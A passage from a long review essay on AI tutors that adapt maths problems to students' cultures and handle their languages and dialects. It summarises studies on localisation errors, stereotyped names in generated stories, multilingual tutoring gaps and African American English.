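- localised, if a local equivalent of the same type replaced it
- generalised, if the new item was vaguer
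- type changed, if something of a different type replaced it
- missing, if it disappeared

In one of the problems, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon $5 for her first tooth, $1 for each of the next three, and half as much for each of the last two. The answer is 5 + 3 + 1, or $9. In Claude's Sicilian version, the coders labelled four items like this:

| English | Sicilian version | Label |
|---|---|---|
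| Sharon | Carmela | localised |
| dollars | euro | localised |
| $ | euro (the word) | type changed |
| tooth fairy | Fatina di li denti | preserved |

The mathematics is unchanged, and the result looks like a problem written for a child in Palermo. But the labels record what changed, not whether the change was good. Many Italian children have traditionally expected a mouse to collect their teeth, so a teacher might have replaced the tooth fairy, or kept her because children now know her from films. The labels also don't reflect whether amounts still make sense. A coder would mark five dollars as "localised" whether it became five euros, which is harmless, or five Pakistani rupees, which are worth about two American cents.

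All three models made the same type of change in 62.5 per cent of cases, but they produced the same word or phrase in only 33.5 per cent. For instance, all three might replace Sarah with an Italian name, but one might use Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. The 33.5 per cent includes items that all three left unchanged, so they agreed on a replacement less often than that.

Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision as well as a technical one. Claude localised the most and GPT-4.1 preserved the most in every language, which supports their conclusion well. The models' disagreement over particular words is weaker evidence. Each model adapted each problem only once per language, at a setting that encourages varied wording, so we don't know how often Claude would have chosen different words if run again. Disagreement over names is also harmless, because a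 class doesn't need every model to choose the same name.

### Measuring the loss of variety

A more worrying pattern appears when the adapted problems are read together. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with Shannon entropy, which depends on how many different values occur and how evenly they occur:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of cases in which a value occurs, and the result is in bits. If four names are equally common in a set of problems, each contributes 0.25 × 2 bits, for a total of 2 bits. If the adapted set has only two names, one in 75 per cent of cases and the other in 25 per cent, they contribute 0.75 × 0.415 and 0.25 × 2 bits, for a total of 0.81 bits. The adapted set is less varied than one with two equally common names, which would have 1 bit.

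Variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by an average of 0.21 bits across the types of item. For two of them, Italian and Sicilian with Gemini, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Personal names lost by far the most variety, 2.64 bits, equivalent to going from 48 equally common names to about eight.

The way teachers and software use these models probably explains much of this repetition. The model adapts each problem separately, without access to the names it used in the other 59, so it keeps choosing one of the most likely names. A teacher who checks a single problem sees a suitable Italian name, but her students may notice the same few names recurring over a term of homework.

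Some of the loss is harmless. Terms for money became much less varied in Urdu and Sindhi, but a Pakistani student loses nothing she needs if "dollars" and "$" both become "rupees". Problems with lower scores are worth checking, but they aren't necessarily bad.

### What the models changed and what they got wrong

The models localised 96 per cent of personal names, 94 per cent of currency names and 87 per cent of food items. They nearly always preserved roles such as "student" and events such as a university admission. They also kept American terms for school years, such as "third-graders", though the equivalent is Class 3 in Pakistan, Standard 3 in India and *terza elementare* in Italy. This finding is more reliable for Urdu and Sindhi, which the main coder reads as a native speaker, than for Italian, which neither coder knows. The coders relied partly on Google Translate, which may well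 turn *terza elementare* back into "third grade".

The clearest error occurred in Urdu and Sindhi, where models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-finding competition for Eid, the Muslim festival. Muslims do not hunt for eggs at Eid. The models had replaced the Western holiday with a local one but kept the activity. A child in Karachi would at best be puzzled, and she would have found the problem easier with Easter left in, because she could have treated the egg hunt as a foreign custom.

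Another reported error is less certain. The Bengali prompt specified a teacher in India, but 77 of the 101 references to currency (76 per cent) were to taka, the currency of Bangladesh. In Hindi, the models used rupees every time. Suchdev and Lovato take this as evidence that the models associate Bengali with Bangladesh even when the prompt names India. However, Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee "taka", and Indian banknotes carry the word in Bengali script. The symbols ৳ and ₹ distinguish the two currencies, but a model that writes out the word may be correct.

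The other Bengali example, a Western song replaced by "Amar Sonar Bangla", has a similar problem. The song is the national anthem of Bangladesh, but Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Calcutta, wrote it long before Bangladesh existed, and people sing it in India too. So it isn't foreign to an Indian classroom, though it may be an odd choice for one.

Suchdev and Lovato consulted colleagues about doubtful cases in the languages they didn't know. They also had a second coder label 15 per cent of the data, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was highest, at 0.91, for Bengali, which neither of them knows. Two people can apply the same rules consistently to a translation and still misjudge how a child in Kolkata would understand the original.

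### Who excels and who struggles

Even when a character's name suits the country, a generated story can give that character a stereotyped role. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 in late 2023. Some prompts asked for a story in which an American star student helps a struggling one in a school subject. These prompts mentioned no names, races or genders, so any such details about the two students came from the models.

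With 15 subjects, five models and 1,000 stories for each combination, there were 75,000 stories of this kind. Some of the names appeared in them this often:

| Name | As the star student | As the struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 |

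Maria is the struggling student in 18 per cent of all these stories. In one by Claude 2.0, she has recently moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, until John, the star of the class, teaches it to her. The story attributes her failure to trouble with reading and writing, which keeps her in the role the model usually gave her even though she should have been the expert in this subject.

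Amari, a mostly Black name, and Priya are exceptions only in PaLM 2's output, where all their successes occur. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024), a companion paper, adds that each model cast Priya either always as a star or always as a struggling student, while Sarah played both roles in every model. A student called Priya would therefore have seen her name in the same role every time, and that role would have depended on which product her school had bought.

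In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once. Such extreme ratios don't measure how strongly the model associates a name with low ability. Like the models in the word-problem audit, Claude tended to repeat the most likely name for a role, so a modest association in its training text could produce a huge difference in output. That difference still matters to students, because the stories are what they read.

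Shieh and colleagues warn that such stories could cause stereotype threat, in which people reminded of a stereotype about their group perform worse. They did not test this on readers, and psychologists have had trouble reproducing the effect. Paulette Flore and colleagues (2018), for example, found no sign of it in a maths test with about 2,000 Dutch secondary school students. A simpler and better objection is that a tutor that repeatedly writes Maria as the weak student teaches the whole class something false about who is good at school.

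All five models are long out of date. More recent research on generated stories covers other questions, so it does not show whether current models still give Maria the same role.

### One story for 193 nationalities

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked whether stories for Indian and American children differ in plot and values or only in details. They had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 12B, so these too were small or old.

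They then trained a program to predict the nationality from the text. On GPT-4o Mini's stories it scored 0.97 out of 1, where random guessing would score 0.005. Its score fell to the level of random guessing after they removed the 11 per cent of the vocabulary most closely associated with each nationality. For the other models, the figure was between 9 and 17 per cent.

The remaining text was often the same sentence with a blank to fill in. "There lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by Timmy in America, Liwei in China and Arjun in India. The sport a boy loved to play changed between baseball, cricket and hockey. A school in Canada was named Maplewood, and one in South Korea was named after the hanbok, a traditional dress, which is an unlikely name for a school.

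Bhatt and colleagues call this templated localisation and contrast it with holistic localisation, in which the plot and setting change too. In their example of holistic localisation, a story about an American who notices he has too much change from a bagel shop becomes one about a driver in Mumbai who turns his auto-rickshaw round in heavy traffic to return a passenger's bag.

The evidence for a shared template is good but not overwhelming. Eleven per cent is a share of distinct words, which could mean thousands of words in a collection of 120,625 stories. Stories for different nationalities became more alike after the removal, but the overlap stayed small. For GPT-4o Mini, the share of four-word sequences that two stories had in common rose from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. Stronger evidence is that stories for different nationalities overlapped at least 70 per cent as much as stories for the same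 nationality.

They also compared the removed words with a published list of national stereotypes. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words in GPT-4o Mini's stories were offensive on average. These averages may be based on very few words, since under 2 per cent of the removed words matched the list even for Australia, which had the highest share. Three people had rated each stereotype, so a single matching word would produce an average in whole numbers or thirds. The ten highest country averages all fit this pattern, such as 3.667 for Syria.

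A template can suit a practice problem, where the mathematics has to stay the same, but it is less suited to a reading lesson. The teacher Ladson-Billings describes brought in rap lyrics because the children already knew how they worked. A tutor that just changes Timmy's name to Arjun in a story gives an Indian student nothing comparable to build on.

Country and gender can also interact. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son in families from 35 countries. Stories for sons used 8.5 per cent more words about acting and achieving, and 6.7 per cent fewer about caring and belonging. Sons' stories had more words about acting for every country, but the gap ranged from 0.4 per cent for the Philippines to 16 per cent for Iran. In a story of 150 words, the average gap is less than half a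 word. Human readers' impressions of how active the characters were also matched these counts only weakly, so a parent might notice the pattern, like the repeated names, only across many stories.

### Explanations made of food

Weissburg and colleagues noticed that models sometimes filled explanations with references to a student's background that were irrelevant to the subject. The models also often answered in Spanish when the student was described as Hispanic, even though the prompt was in English.

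In *Describing Data Structures through Culture*, Lemus, Lunn and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to explain basic computing ideas to Hispanic students in early 2025. Food was the most common source of examples, followed by family and celebrations. When the prompt said only "Hispanic or Latin", the models mostly used Mexican references such as tacos and tamales. But the researchers had in mind students in the south-eastern United States and Puerto Rico, where Puerto Ricans and Cubans far outnumber Mexicans.

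Naming the nationality helped. For Honduras, ChatGPT explained a hash table, which uses a key to find a stored item quickly, through bus routes and their numbers. For Guatemala, it used fiambre, an elaborate salad. Mistral's model was less inventive. For five nationalities, it explained hash tables through a recipe book and changed only the dishes.

Two of the researchers, both Hispanic, rated how culturally relevant each answer was, but an analogy can rate highly and still be wrong. A linked list is a chain in which each item points to the next, so a program can reach the third item only through the first two. Mistral's model explained this with ajiaco, a Colombian soup, and wrote that you can't go straight to the corn but have to follow the chain from the chicken to the potatoes. The analogy fails because a person eating the soup can take the corn first. For Puerto Rico, Meta's model used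 a conga line at a festival, where each dancer holds on to the one in front and a newcomer can join by breaking a single link. Both examples draw on the student's supposed culture, but only the conga line shows how a linked list works.

### Pipelines that control the changes

A developer can avoid some of these errors by not leaving the choice of replacements to the model. Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Culture Gap*, built such a pipeline for maths problems in 18 African languages:

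1. A language model finds the personal names, organisations and currencies in the English problem.
2. Software replaces them with entries from lists that volunteers compiled for each language, using unisex names so that the pronouns still fit.
3. A language model translates the altered problem, with an ordinary translation of the original as a guide.
4. Software checks that the old names have gone, the new ones are there and the problem uses a single currency. If a check fails, the pipeline keeps the ordinary translation.

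Lists like these would also help with variety, since software can pick from them evenly. But the pipeline is designed to make only surface changes. It leaves food and animals unchanged because replacing them tended to produce sentences that made little sense, and it rejects any text that differs too much from the ordinary translation. These limits would prevent it from producing an Eid egg hunt, but also from removing an Easter egg hunt.

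An adapted problem can still get the economics wrong. In the paper's main example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2 per cent interest a month. In the Swahili version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings on the same terms. That is less than a dollar in Kenya or Tanzania, and few people would arrange a three-month loan for so little.

Azime and colleagues set out to test models rather than teach children. They found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by as much as 9 per cent when the problems had local names and currencies. If a tutor marks answers by solving the localised problem itself, it could wrongly correct students more often when the problems fit their culture. Marking against the original problem's answer would avoid this, provided the localised version keeps the same numbers.

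### Review by software and by teachers

Ikram, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, used a model to check the problems instead. GPT-5.2 rewrote 600 maths problems around 20 interests such as basketball. Four separately prompted checkers then judged whether each problem was solvable, realistic, readable and authentic (meaning relatable and suited to the age group). The system revised any problem that failed.

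In one example, a slice of pizza measures 7 inches from tip to crust. The basketball version used 7 inches as the radius of the court's centre circle. The checker objected that the circle was far too small, so the revision changed inches to feet, and the checker passed it. A student who plays basketball would know that the real radius is 6 feet.

The generated problems rarely failed on solvability and most often failed on realism and authenticity. One round of revision fixed many of the failures, according to the checkers. Three people then judged 45 of the problems. They agreed moderately on realism (kappa 0.31) but barely more than they would have by chance on authenticity (kappa 0.02). The checker matched their majority judgement about half the time. If three adults can't agree on what a middle school student would find relatable, training a better checker on their judgements won't help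 much, and Ramsden would ask the student instead.

*Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a similar system, running on GPT-4o, with eight seventh-grade teachers in the United States. The teachers produced 212 problems for their classes, based on surveys of their students' interests. They accepted 166 without changes and made 179 requests about the other 46. In many requests, teachers adjusted the topic, names or location. Other requests were about realism; one teacher, for example, pointed out that people don't eat half a box of mac and cheese.

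The students were less satisfied. In 83 of their 422 sets of comments, they said that they liked the topic, and in 160 they said that they didn't or that it played no part in their lives. One student was listening to Taylor Swift when a problem about her came up and called it perfect, while another hated her music. The teachers had matched the problems to interests that were common in the class, which is usually all a teacher with a hundred students can do. Those shared interests were too general a guide to what individual students liked, and ethnicity is an even more general one.

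The rewriting also made the problems harder to read. Their average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 4.4 to 6.6, perhaps because the system had been told it was writing for seventh-graders. The new level suits their age, but weaker readers would notice the harder text before the more familiar setting.

Reviewing material for culture is harder for teachers than reviewing it for interests. In *LLMs to Support K-12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that suggests cultural adaptations of lessons and scores the teacher's own attempts. Before the pilot, the four teachers rated their confidence in spotting opportunities for adaptation between 3 and 5 out of 5, and afterwards all four rated it 5. One teacher had earlier admitted, "I can just make assumptions." Confidence is a doubtful measure of success here, since Curtis and colleagues objected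 to competence training partly because it left doctors sure they had done enough.

### Whether adapted material helps students learn

A student can like an adapted problem better, solve it more successfully, or learn more from it, and these are separate results. Someone may enjoy a problem about *Call of Duty* and get it right because she knows the game, then do no better on next week's test. To measure learning, researchers have to test students afterwards on problems that haven't been adapted.

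Research on using language models to personalise problems to students' interests has had mixed results. Walkington and colleagues' review describes one study in which such problems improved elementary students' motivation, interest and performance. In another, students in grades 3 to 5 preferred the generated problems to ones written by people but performed about the same on both. Because the second study compared generated problems with human-written ones, it provides little evidence about personalisation itself.

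Better evidence predates language models. In 2013, Candace Walkington published an experiment with 145 ninth-graders who were using algebra software from Carnegie Learning, the company that now makes LiveHint AI. For one unit, some of the students received problems matched to their interests. Those students worked faster and more accurately than the others, most clearly when turning a story into an equation. In a later unit, when everyone had ordinary problems, they were still better at writing equations. That is a sign of learning, but people had written the problems carefully, using surveys and interviews with students, and the experiment tested the effect of matching problems to students' interests, not their culture.

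Students' interests only partly overlap with their culture. A Somali girl in Minneapolis may care most about basketball and be bored by a problem about her grandmother's cooking. On cultural familiarity, Suchdev and Lovato cite a 2026 study by Ntumi and colleagues, who found that unfamiliar settings increased students' mental load while familiar ones improved clarity and engagement. These results fit the wedding experiment, but they don't measure how much students learned.

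Ellen Kisker, Jerry Lipka and colleagues (2012) tested whether adapted material helps by evaluating *Math in a Cultural Context*, a set of lessons that educators developed over years with Yup'ik elders in Alaska. The elders' knowledge shaped the mathematics itself, not just the names in the problems. Second-graders learned about measuring and place value through activities such as picking berries and gathering eggs. The researchers randomly assigned schools to use the lessons or continue as usual, and the lessons produced moderately large gains in mathematics. Students who were not Alaska Native also gained, so some of the benefit may have come from well-designed lessons and teacher training rather than familiarity.

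The largest effects come from an ethnic studies course rather than a mathematics course. In *The Causal Effects of Cultural Relevance*, Thomas Dee and Emily Penner (2017) studied the course in San Francisco high schools, where ninth-graders discussed identity, discrimination and the history of their communities. The schools automatically enrolled students whose average grade the year before was below 2.0 on a four-point scale, though they could opt out. Students with averages of 1.9 and 2.1 are much alike, so a sudden difference in results at the cut-off is probably due to the course. Dee and Penner estimated that taking it raised attendance by 21 percentage points and average grades by 1.4 points. With Sade Bonilla, they later found that more of these students finished high school and went on to college.

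Effects this large are rare in education and deserve some suspicion. Richard Sander and Abraham Wyner have argued that there were too few students, and enrolment was too irregular, to support them. The estimates also apply only to students near the cut-off, who were at risk of dropping out and had the most to gain from attending more often. Even if Dee and Penner are right, they measured the effect of a year with a committed teacher and a new subject, so their results aren't evidence that a tutor helps students by changing Sharon to Carmela.

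Surface localisation therefore has modest benefits. It can help a student who does not know what a bake sale is, and it is worth doing when it takes little effort and someone who knows the culture checks it. There is little reason to expect it to improve her grasp of ratios. When a tutor does adapt problems, the student is probably the best source for the setting. One of the seventh-graders wrote that students should be able to put in their own interests. A tutor can ask for a topic before it writes the first problem, without guessing where the student's family comes from, and a student who prefers plain numbers can say so.

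## Languages, dialects and the student's own voice

Setting a problem in a familiar market helps little if the tutor can't understand what the student writes about it. A tutor can handle a student's language badly in three ways. It may misunderstand a student who writes in Telugu or in a dialect of English. It may understand her but teach her less well, by explaining poorly or giving away more answers. Or it may replace her way of writing with a more standard one without telling her. A model that understands a dialect better may still rewrite it, so each failure needs its own test.

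### Tutoring in seven languages

Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Command A, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The models worked in English and six other languages on four tasks:

- **Misconceptions:** read a maths question and a student's wrong answer, and pick the mistaken idea behind it from four options.
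- **Feedback:** pick the comment that fits the wrong answer, again from four options.
- **Tutoring:** lead a weaker model, which plays a student with a wrong solution, to the right answer without revealing it.
- **Translation grading:** mark two translations of an English sentence, one of which has a word swapped for a random one, and give that one the lower mark.

Averaging the six models' scores, with the instructions in English, gives these results in per cent:

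| Language | Misconceptions | Feedback | Tutoring | Translation grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5 | 41.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Ukrainian | 94.4 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Arabic | 92.2 | 34.9 | 75.4 | 98.5 |
| Hindi | 92.4 | 35.5 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| Farsi | 92.4 | 34.4 | 69.4 | 95.0 |
| Telugu | 89.9 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 53.0 |
| Czech | 94.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 98.4 |

The tutoring score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the simulated student reached the right answer, and how often she did so before the tutor revealed it. In Czech, Mistral's student reached the right answer in 52.5 per cent of conversations, but in 51 per cent the tutor had already revealed it. She therefore reached it first in only 1.5 per cent, which gives a score of 2 × 52.5 × 1.5 / (52.5 + 1.5) = 2.9. An ordinary average would be 27, which would overrate a tutor that hands out answers.

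The models could diagnose a mistake in Telugu or Czech almost as well as in English, but they were much worse at holding a useful conversation about it. Even GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 94.7 in English but only 50.1 in Telugu and 43.8 in Czech. It gave the answer away in 2.5 per cent of English conversations and 32.5 per cent of Czech ones. A school that tested a model only on multiple-choice questions would miss this gap.

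A shortage of text probably explains much of the Telugu result. About 96 million people speak Telugu, but it makes up only 0.02 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, while English makes up nearly 43 per cent. The Czech result is harder to explain, since the models did well in Czech on the other tasks. The researchers read the Czech conversations and found that the level of formality changed distractingly often. They also suspect that the language Czech teachers use in class rarely appears online.

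Some low scores have little to do with language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer away in 84 per cent of its English conversations, so it tutored about as badly in English as in the other languages. The feedback task was hard in every language because models tended to pick the comment that explained the right answer over the one that addressed the student's mistake.

The comparison with English is also imperfect because translation software produced the non-English questions, which the researchers found harder to follow than the originals. In the tutoring task, the weaker model playing the student also had to work in Telugu and Czech. Comparisons between models within one language are more reliable, because all six received the same material.

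System prompts in English usually worked better than prompts in a school's own language. Claude identified 92.9 per cent of the misconceptions in Ukrainian with English instructions, but only 56.6 per cent with Ukrainian instructions. Mistral's rate in Telugu fell from 89.7 per cent with English instructions to 35.5 per cent with Telugu ones. GPT-4o's results on this task hardly changed. The translated instructions may have read a little unnaturally, but a school can easily run both versions and compare them.

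### An attempt at ten African languages

In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for missing text with dictionaries, which exist for about three-quarters of the world's languages. They collected 194,792 entries for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, and native speakers checked the entries. The team then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn entries into practice dialogues between a learner and a tutor.

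Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were trained on this material in two stages, first to imitate the dialogues and then, using pairs of answers, to make the better answer in each pair more likely. The second stage did little on its own, because a model with very little Tigrinya produces few good answers to reinforce. After both stages, the average score from an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, rose from 58.5 to 69.9 per cent for Llama and from 59.9 to 65.9 per cent for Gemma.

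These tutors use English to teach African languages to English-speaking beginners, so a girl in Kano who wants fractions explained in Hausa would need a different tutor. A language model whose proficiency in Tigrinya is uncertain produced the scores, and the evaluation involved no learners. Belay and colleagues plan to generate material in the African languages themselves, which would be a more direct step towards tutoring the people who speak them.

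### Questions in African American English

More than 30 million people speak African American English, which has its own grammatical rules. "He be working" means he works regularly, and speakers wouldn't normally use it to say he is working right now. An AI tutor that explains the sentence as an informal way of saying "He is working" gets its meaning wrong.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model rewrite 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic problems in the dialect. They then gave both versions to seven models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open ones. Accuracy fell for every model in every area:

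| Area | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, dialect | Average fall, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

All seven models also wrote their explanations in simpler prose when replying to the dialect, with more pronouns, more positive words and more tentative wording. The simpler prose is more worrying because accuracy also fell, so a student may get a wrong explanation that is friendly and easy to read.

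The size of the fall may not carry over to real tutoring. Speakers of the dialect rated sample sentences from the rewriting method 7.97 out of 10 for realism, but few people would phrase a law exam that way. Errors in the rewriting may also account for some of the loss, since Zhou and colleagues measured 93.7 per cent equivalence in meaning when they converted the questions back into standard English. By contrast, small dialect differences in real students' maths answers did not change the marks GPT models gave.

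Changing the prompt reduced the gap considerably. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the exam questions was 10.7 points lower in the dialect than in standard English. Telling the model to answer as an expert teacher cut the gap to 7.9 points, and telling it to recognise the dialect cut it to 6.9. A prompt that combined several such instructions cut it to 4.8, and accuracy in standard English rose slightly. A school can add instructions like these to a system prompt at almost no cost.

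A voice tutor can transcribe a student's speech wrongly before the language model receives it. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that leading commercial speech recognisers had an average error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Recognisers have improved since, but a school should still test a voice tutor with its own students.

### Which English a model prefers

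*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes an audit of six open models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3 Medium, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had Gemini translate 17,479 Twitter posts from African American English into standard English. They split each post into a beginning and an ending, then measured the probability each model assigned to the African American English and standard English versions of the ending.

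One post begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Given the possible endings "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room", five of the six models assigned a higher probability to the second. On average, all six assigned higher probabilities to standard endings, even when the post began in the dialect. The tendency toward standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

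Part of this preference may reflect spelling. People spell "Imma" in several ways, so the probability is divided among those spellings, while "I'm going to" has one usual spelling. When the models had to choose between the two endings outright, the results were less uniform. After a dialect beginning, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9 per cent of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the dialect one 63.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 split almost evenly.

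These choices depended heavily on where the researchers cut the sentence. When they cut it at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the dialect ending 60.1 per cent of the time, up from 40.1 per cent. They attribute this to clumsy joins, where the standard ending repeated or dropped a word, so they rely more on the probabilities. The general preference for standard English looks real, but the percentages for individual models are not very reliable.

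The audit also tested understanding by having the models label each post as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers translated the posts into standard English and back again. Among posts whose label was the same after translation back, between 13 and 48 per cent got a different label in the standard English version. A tutor that adjusts its help when a student sounds frustrated could misread the student's tone in the same way.

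### Steering a model from inside

The researchers' remedy, activation steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers fed each model 7,000 pairs of beginnings, one in each variety, and recorded the numbers at the last word. They subtracted the standard version's numbers from the dialect version's and averaged the differences. Scaled to a length of 1, this average gives a "dialect direction" for each layer.
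2. They disrupted the dialect words in 1,200 other sentences with random noise, then restored the original numbers in one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for a dialect ending.
3. While the model writes, software adds the dialect direction to the numbers in those four layers.
4. They tried several strengths on 1,000 pairs, fixed one for each model, and tested it on 2,000 new pairs.

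The addition in the third step is:

new state = old state + β × w × v

Here v is the layer's dialect direction, w is the layer's share of the total effect, and β is the overall strength. If β is 0.6 and a layer accounts for half the total effect, the software moves that layer's numbers by 0.3 along v. The model itself doesn't change, so a developer can switch the steering off at any time.

The researchers compared steering with two kinds of prompt and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Averaging their results over the six models gives the share of cases in which a model chose the ending that matched the beginning:

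| Method | After a dialect beginning | After a standard beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38.2% | 84.1% |
| Instruction to treat the varieties as equal | 41.9% | 84.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 45.3% | 85.0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 47.6% | 83.4% |
| Activation steering | 59.7% | 83.2% |

Steering clearly worked best, though the models still chose the standard ending after about 40 per cent of the dialect beginnings. The comparison with the instruction is a little unfair, because the instruction told the model to ignore dialect and judge only by meaning. Asking for the most stylistically consistent ending is closer to what a student would want. In a separate check, asking for this raised the share of matching endings after a dialect beginning by 1 to 7 percentage points for three of the models. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1 and lowered the share by about 3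 points for Phi-4 and 6 for Gemma 3.

Three native speakers then compared new text from the models without knowing which had been steered. They said the steered version matched the dialect better in 73 per cent of judgements, and the ordinary version in 10 per cent. They found the dialect exaggerated in 35 per cent of cases for the ordinary version and 5 per cent for the steered version. The speakers belonged to the research team, so a test with outsiders would be more convincing.

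Most schools could not use this steering method themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. A vendor that runs an open model could use it. The method would suit a tool that continues a student's own sentences. But a tutor mostly replies to the student, and steering might make the tutor reply in her dialect, which she may or may not want.

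### Suggestions that change the writer

The danger to a student's voice is greatest when software finishes her sentences as she types. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this in a 2025 experiment with 118 people in India and the United States. The participants wrote short pieces on subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions and some without.

When Indian participants wrote with the model's suggestions, their writing moved towards American styles, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. The model tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. Indians kept about a quarter of the suggestions and Americans about a fifth, but Indians had to correct them more often and so saved less time.

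These writers could easily refuse each suggestion, and the change appeared only when the researchers compared many texts. They were also adults who already had their own way of writing. A twelve-year-old who is still developing hers may well be easier to influence, though this experiment can't show that. An AI tutor could avoid most of the risk by leaving sentence completion off while a student drafts and asking her what she wants to say next.

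### Correcting without demeaning

A student who writes "My grandmother be up at five every day" in an exam essay will probably lose marks, and if the tutor says nothing, she won't know this until the exam is graded. But if the tutor labels the sentence a mistake, she may conclude that her grandmother speaks badly.

*Teaching Reading to African American Children*, from the American teachers' union AFT, tells teachers that varieties of a language are linguistically equal even when they are not socially equal. It also warns that contempt for a dialect can lead to low expectations of the children who speak it.

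Educators disagree about whether schools should teach students to switch to standard English. Lisa Delpit argued in 1988 that schools should teach the conventions of powerful groups explicitly, because middle-class children learn them at home and other children are judged by them anyway. April Baker-Bell challenged this reasoning in *Linguistic Justice* (2020). She argued that if Black students have to switch to standard English to be taken seriously, schools that teach them to switch are accepting the prejudice and asking the students to adjust to it.

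Baker-Bell's objection is a strong one against examiners and employers, but it is less useful to a tutor, which can't change how an examiner will mark next month's essay. Delpit's approach therefore seems better for exam preparation, as long as the tutor teaches standard English as another variety and doesn't treat the dialect as broken. The tutor could tell the student that "be" marks a habit in her sentence, and that standard English uses the simple present for this, as in "My grandmother gets up at five every day." In a story or a diary, the tutor should leave the sentence alone.

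The tutor also has to distinguish dialect from mistakes. "She working" follows the rules of African American English, but it may be a mistake when written by someone who has just started learning English. The beginner needs a lesson on the verb "to be", while the speaker of African American English needs only to know which form the exam expects. A student in Delhi who writes that the school "preponed" a test is using an ordinary Indian English word for "moved earlier". Models that comment mostly on verbs and spelling when told that a student is an English learner could easily confuse dialect with mistakes. The tutor can ask whether the student would say the sentence that way at home, and who will read it.

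The five clauses for a system prompt don't cover this, so a school could add a sixth: the tutor does not change the student's variety of English unless she asks for it or the assignment requires it, and it shows her every change it suggests. A teacher could check this by comparing the student's draft with the tutor's version.

### When a tutor should use the student's dialect

If correcting a dialect can demean its speakers, a developer might think a respectful tutor should speak it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black American adults how they would want an AI to speak in several settings, including an online course taught by an avatar. For each setting, they could choose standard English, African American English, automatic matching, a switch they controlled, or no preference.

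Across the settings, respondents mostly chose standard English or the switch. Standard English was especially popular for email, while automatic matching was more acceptable in text messages. They were adults recruited online, and most had attended college, so schoolchildren might answer differently. Still, the survey gives developers little reason to have a tutor change its English as soon as a student writes "ain't".

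Evidence on how well models imitate the dialect is mixed. Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge text that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral produced after being given examples of the dialect. The judges generally found it as authentic as transcripts of real speech and mostly inoffensive, although they found Llama's continuations of tweets slightly mocking. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the presence of dialect features at 1.18 in GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews and only 0.18 in real interviews. Text can seem authentic partly because it contains more dialect than people use.

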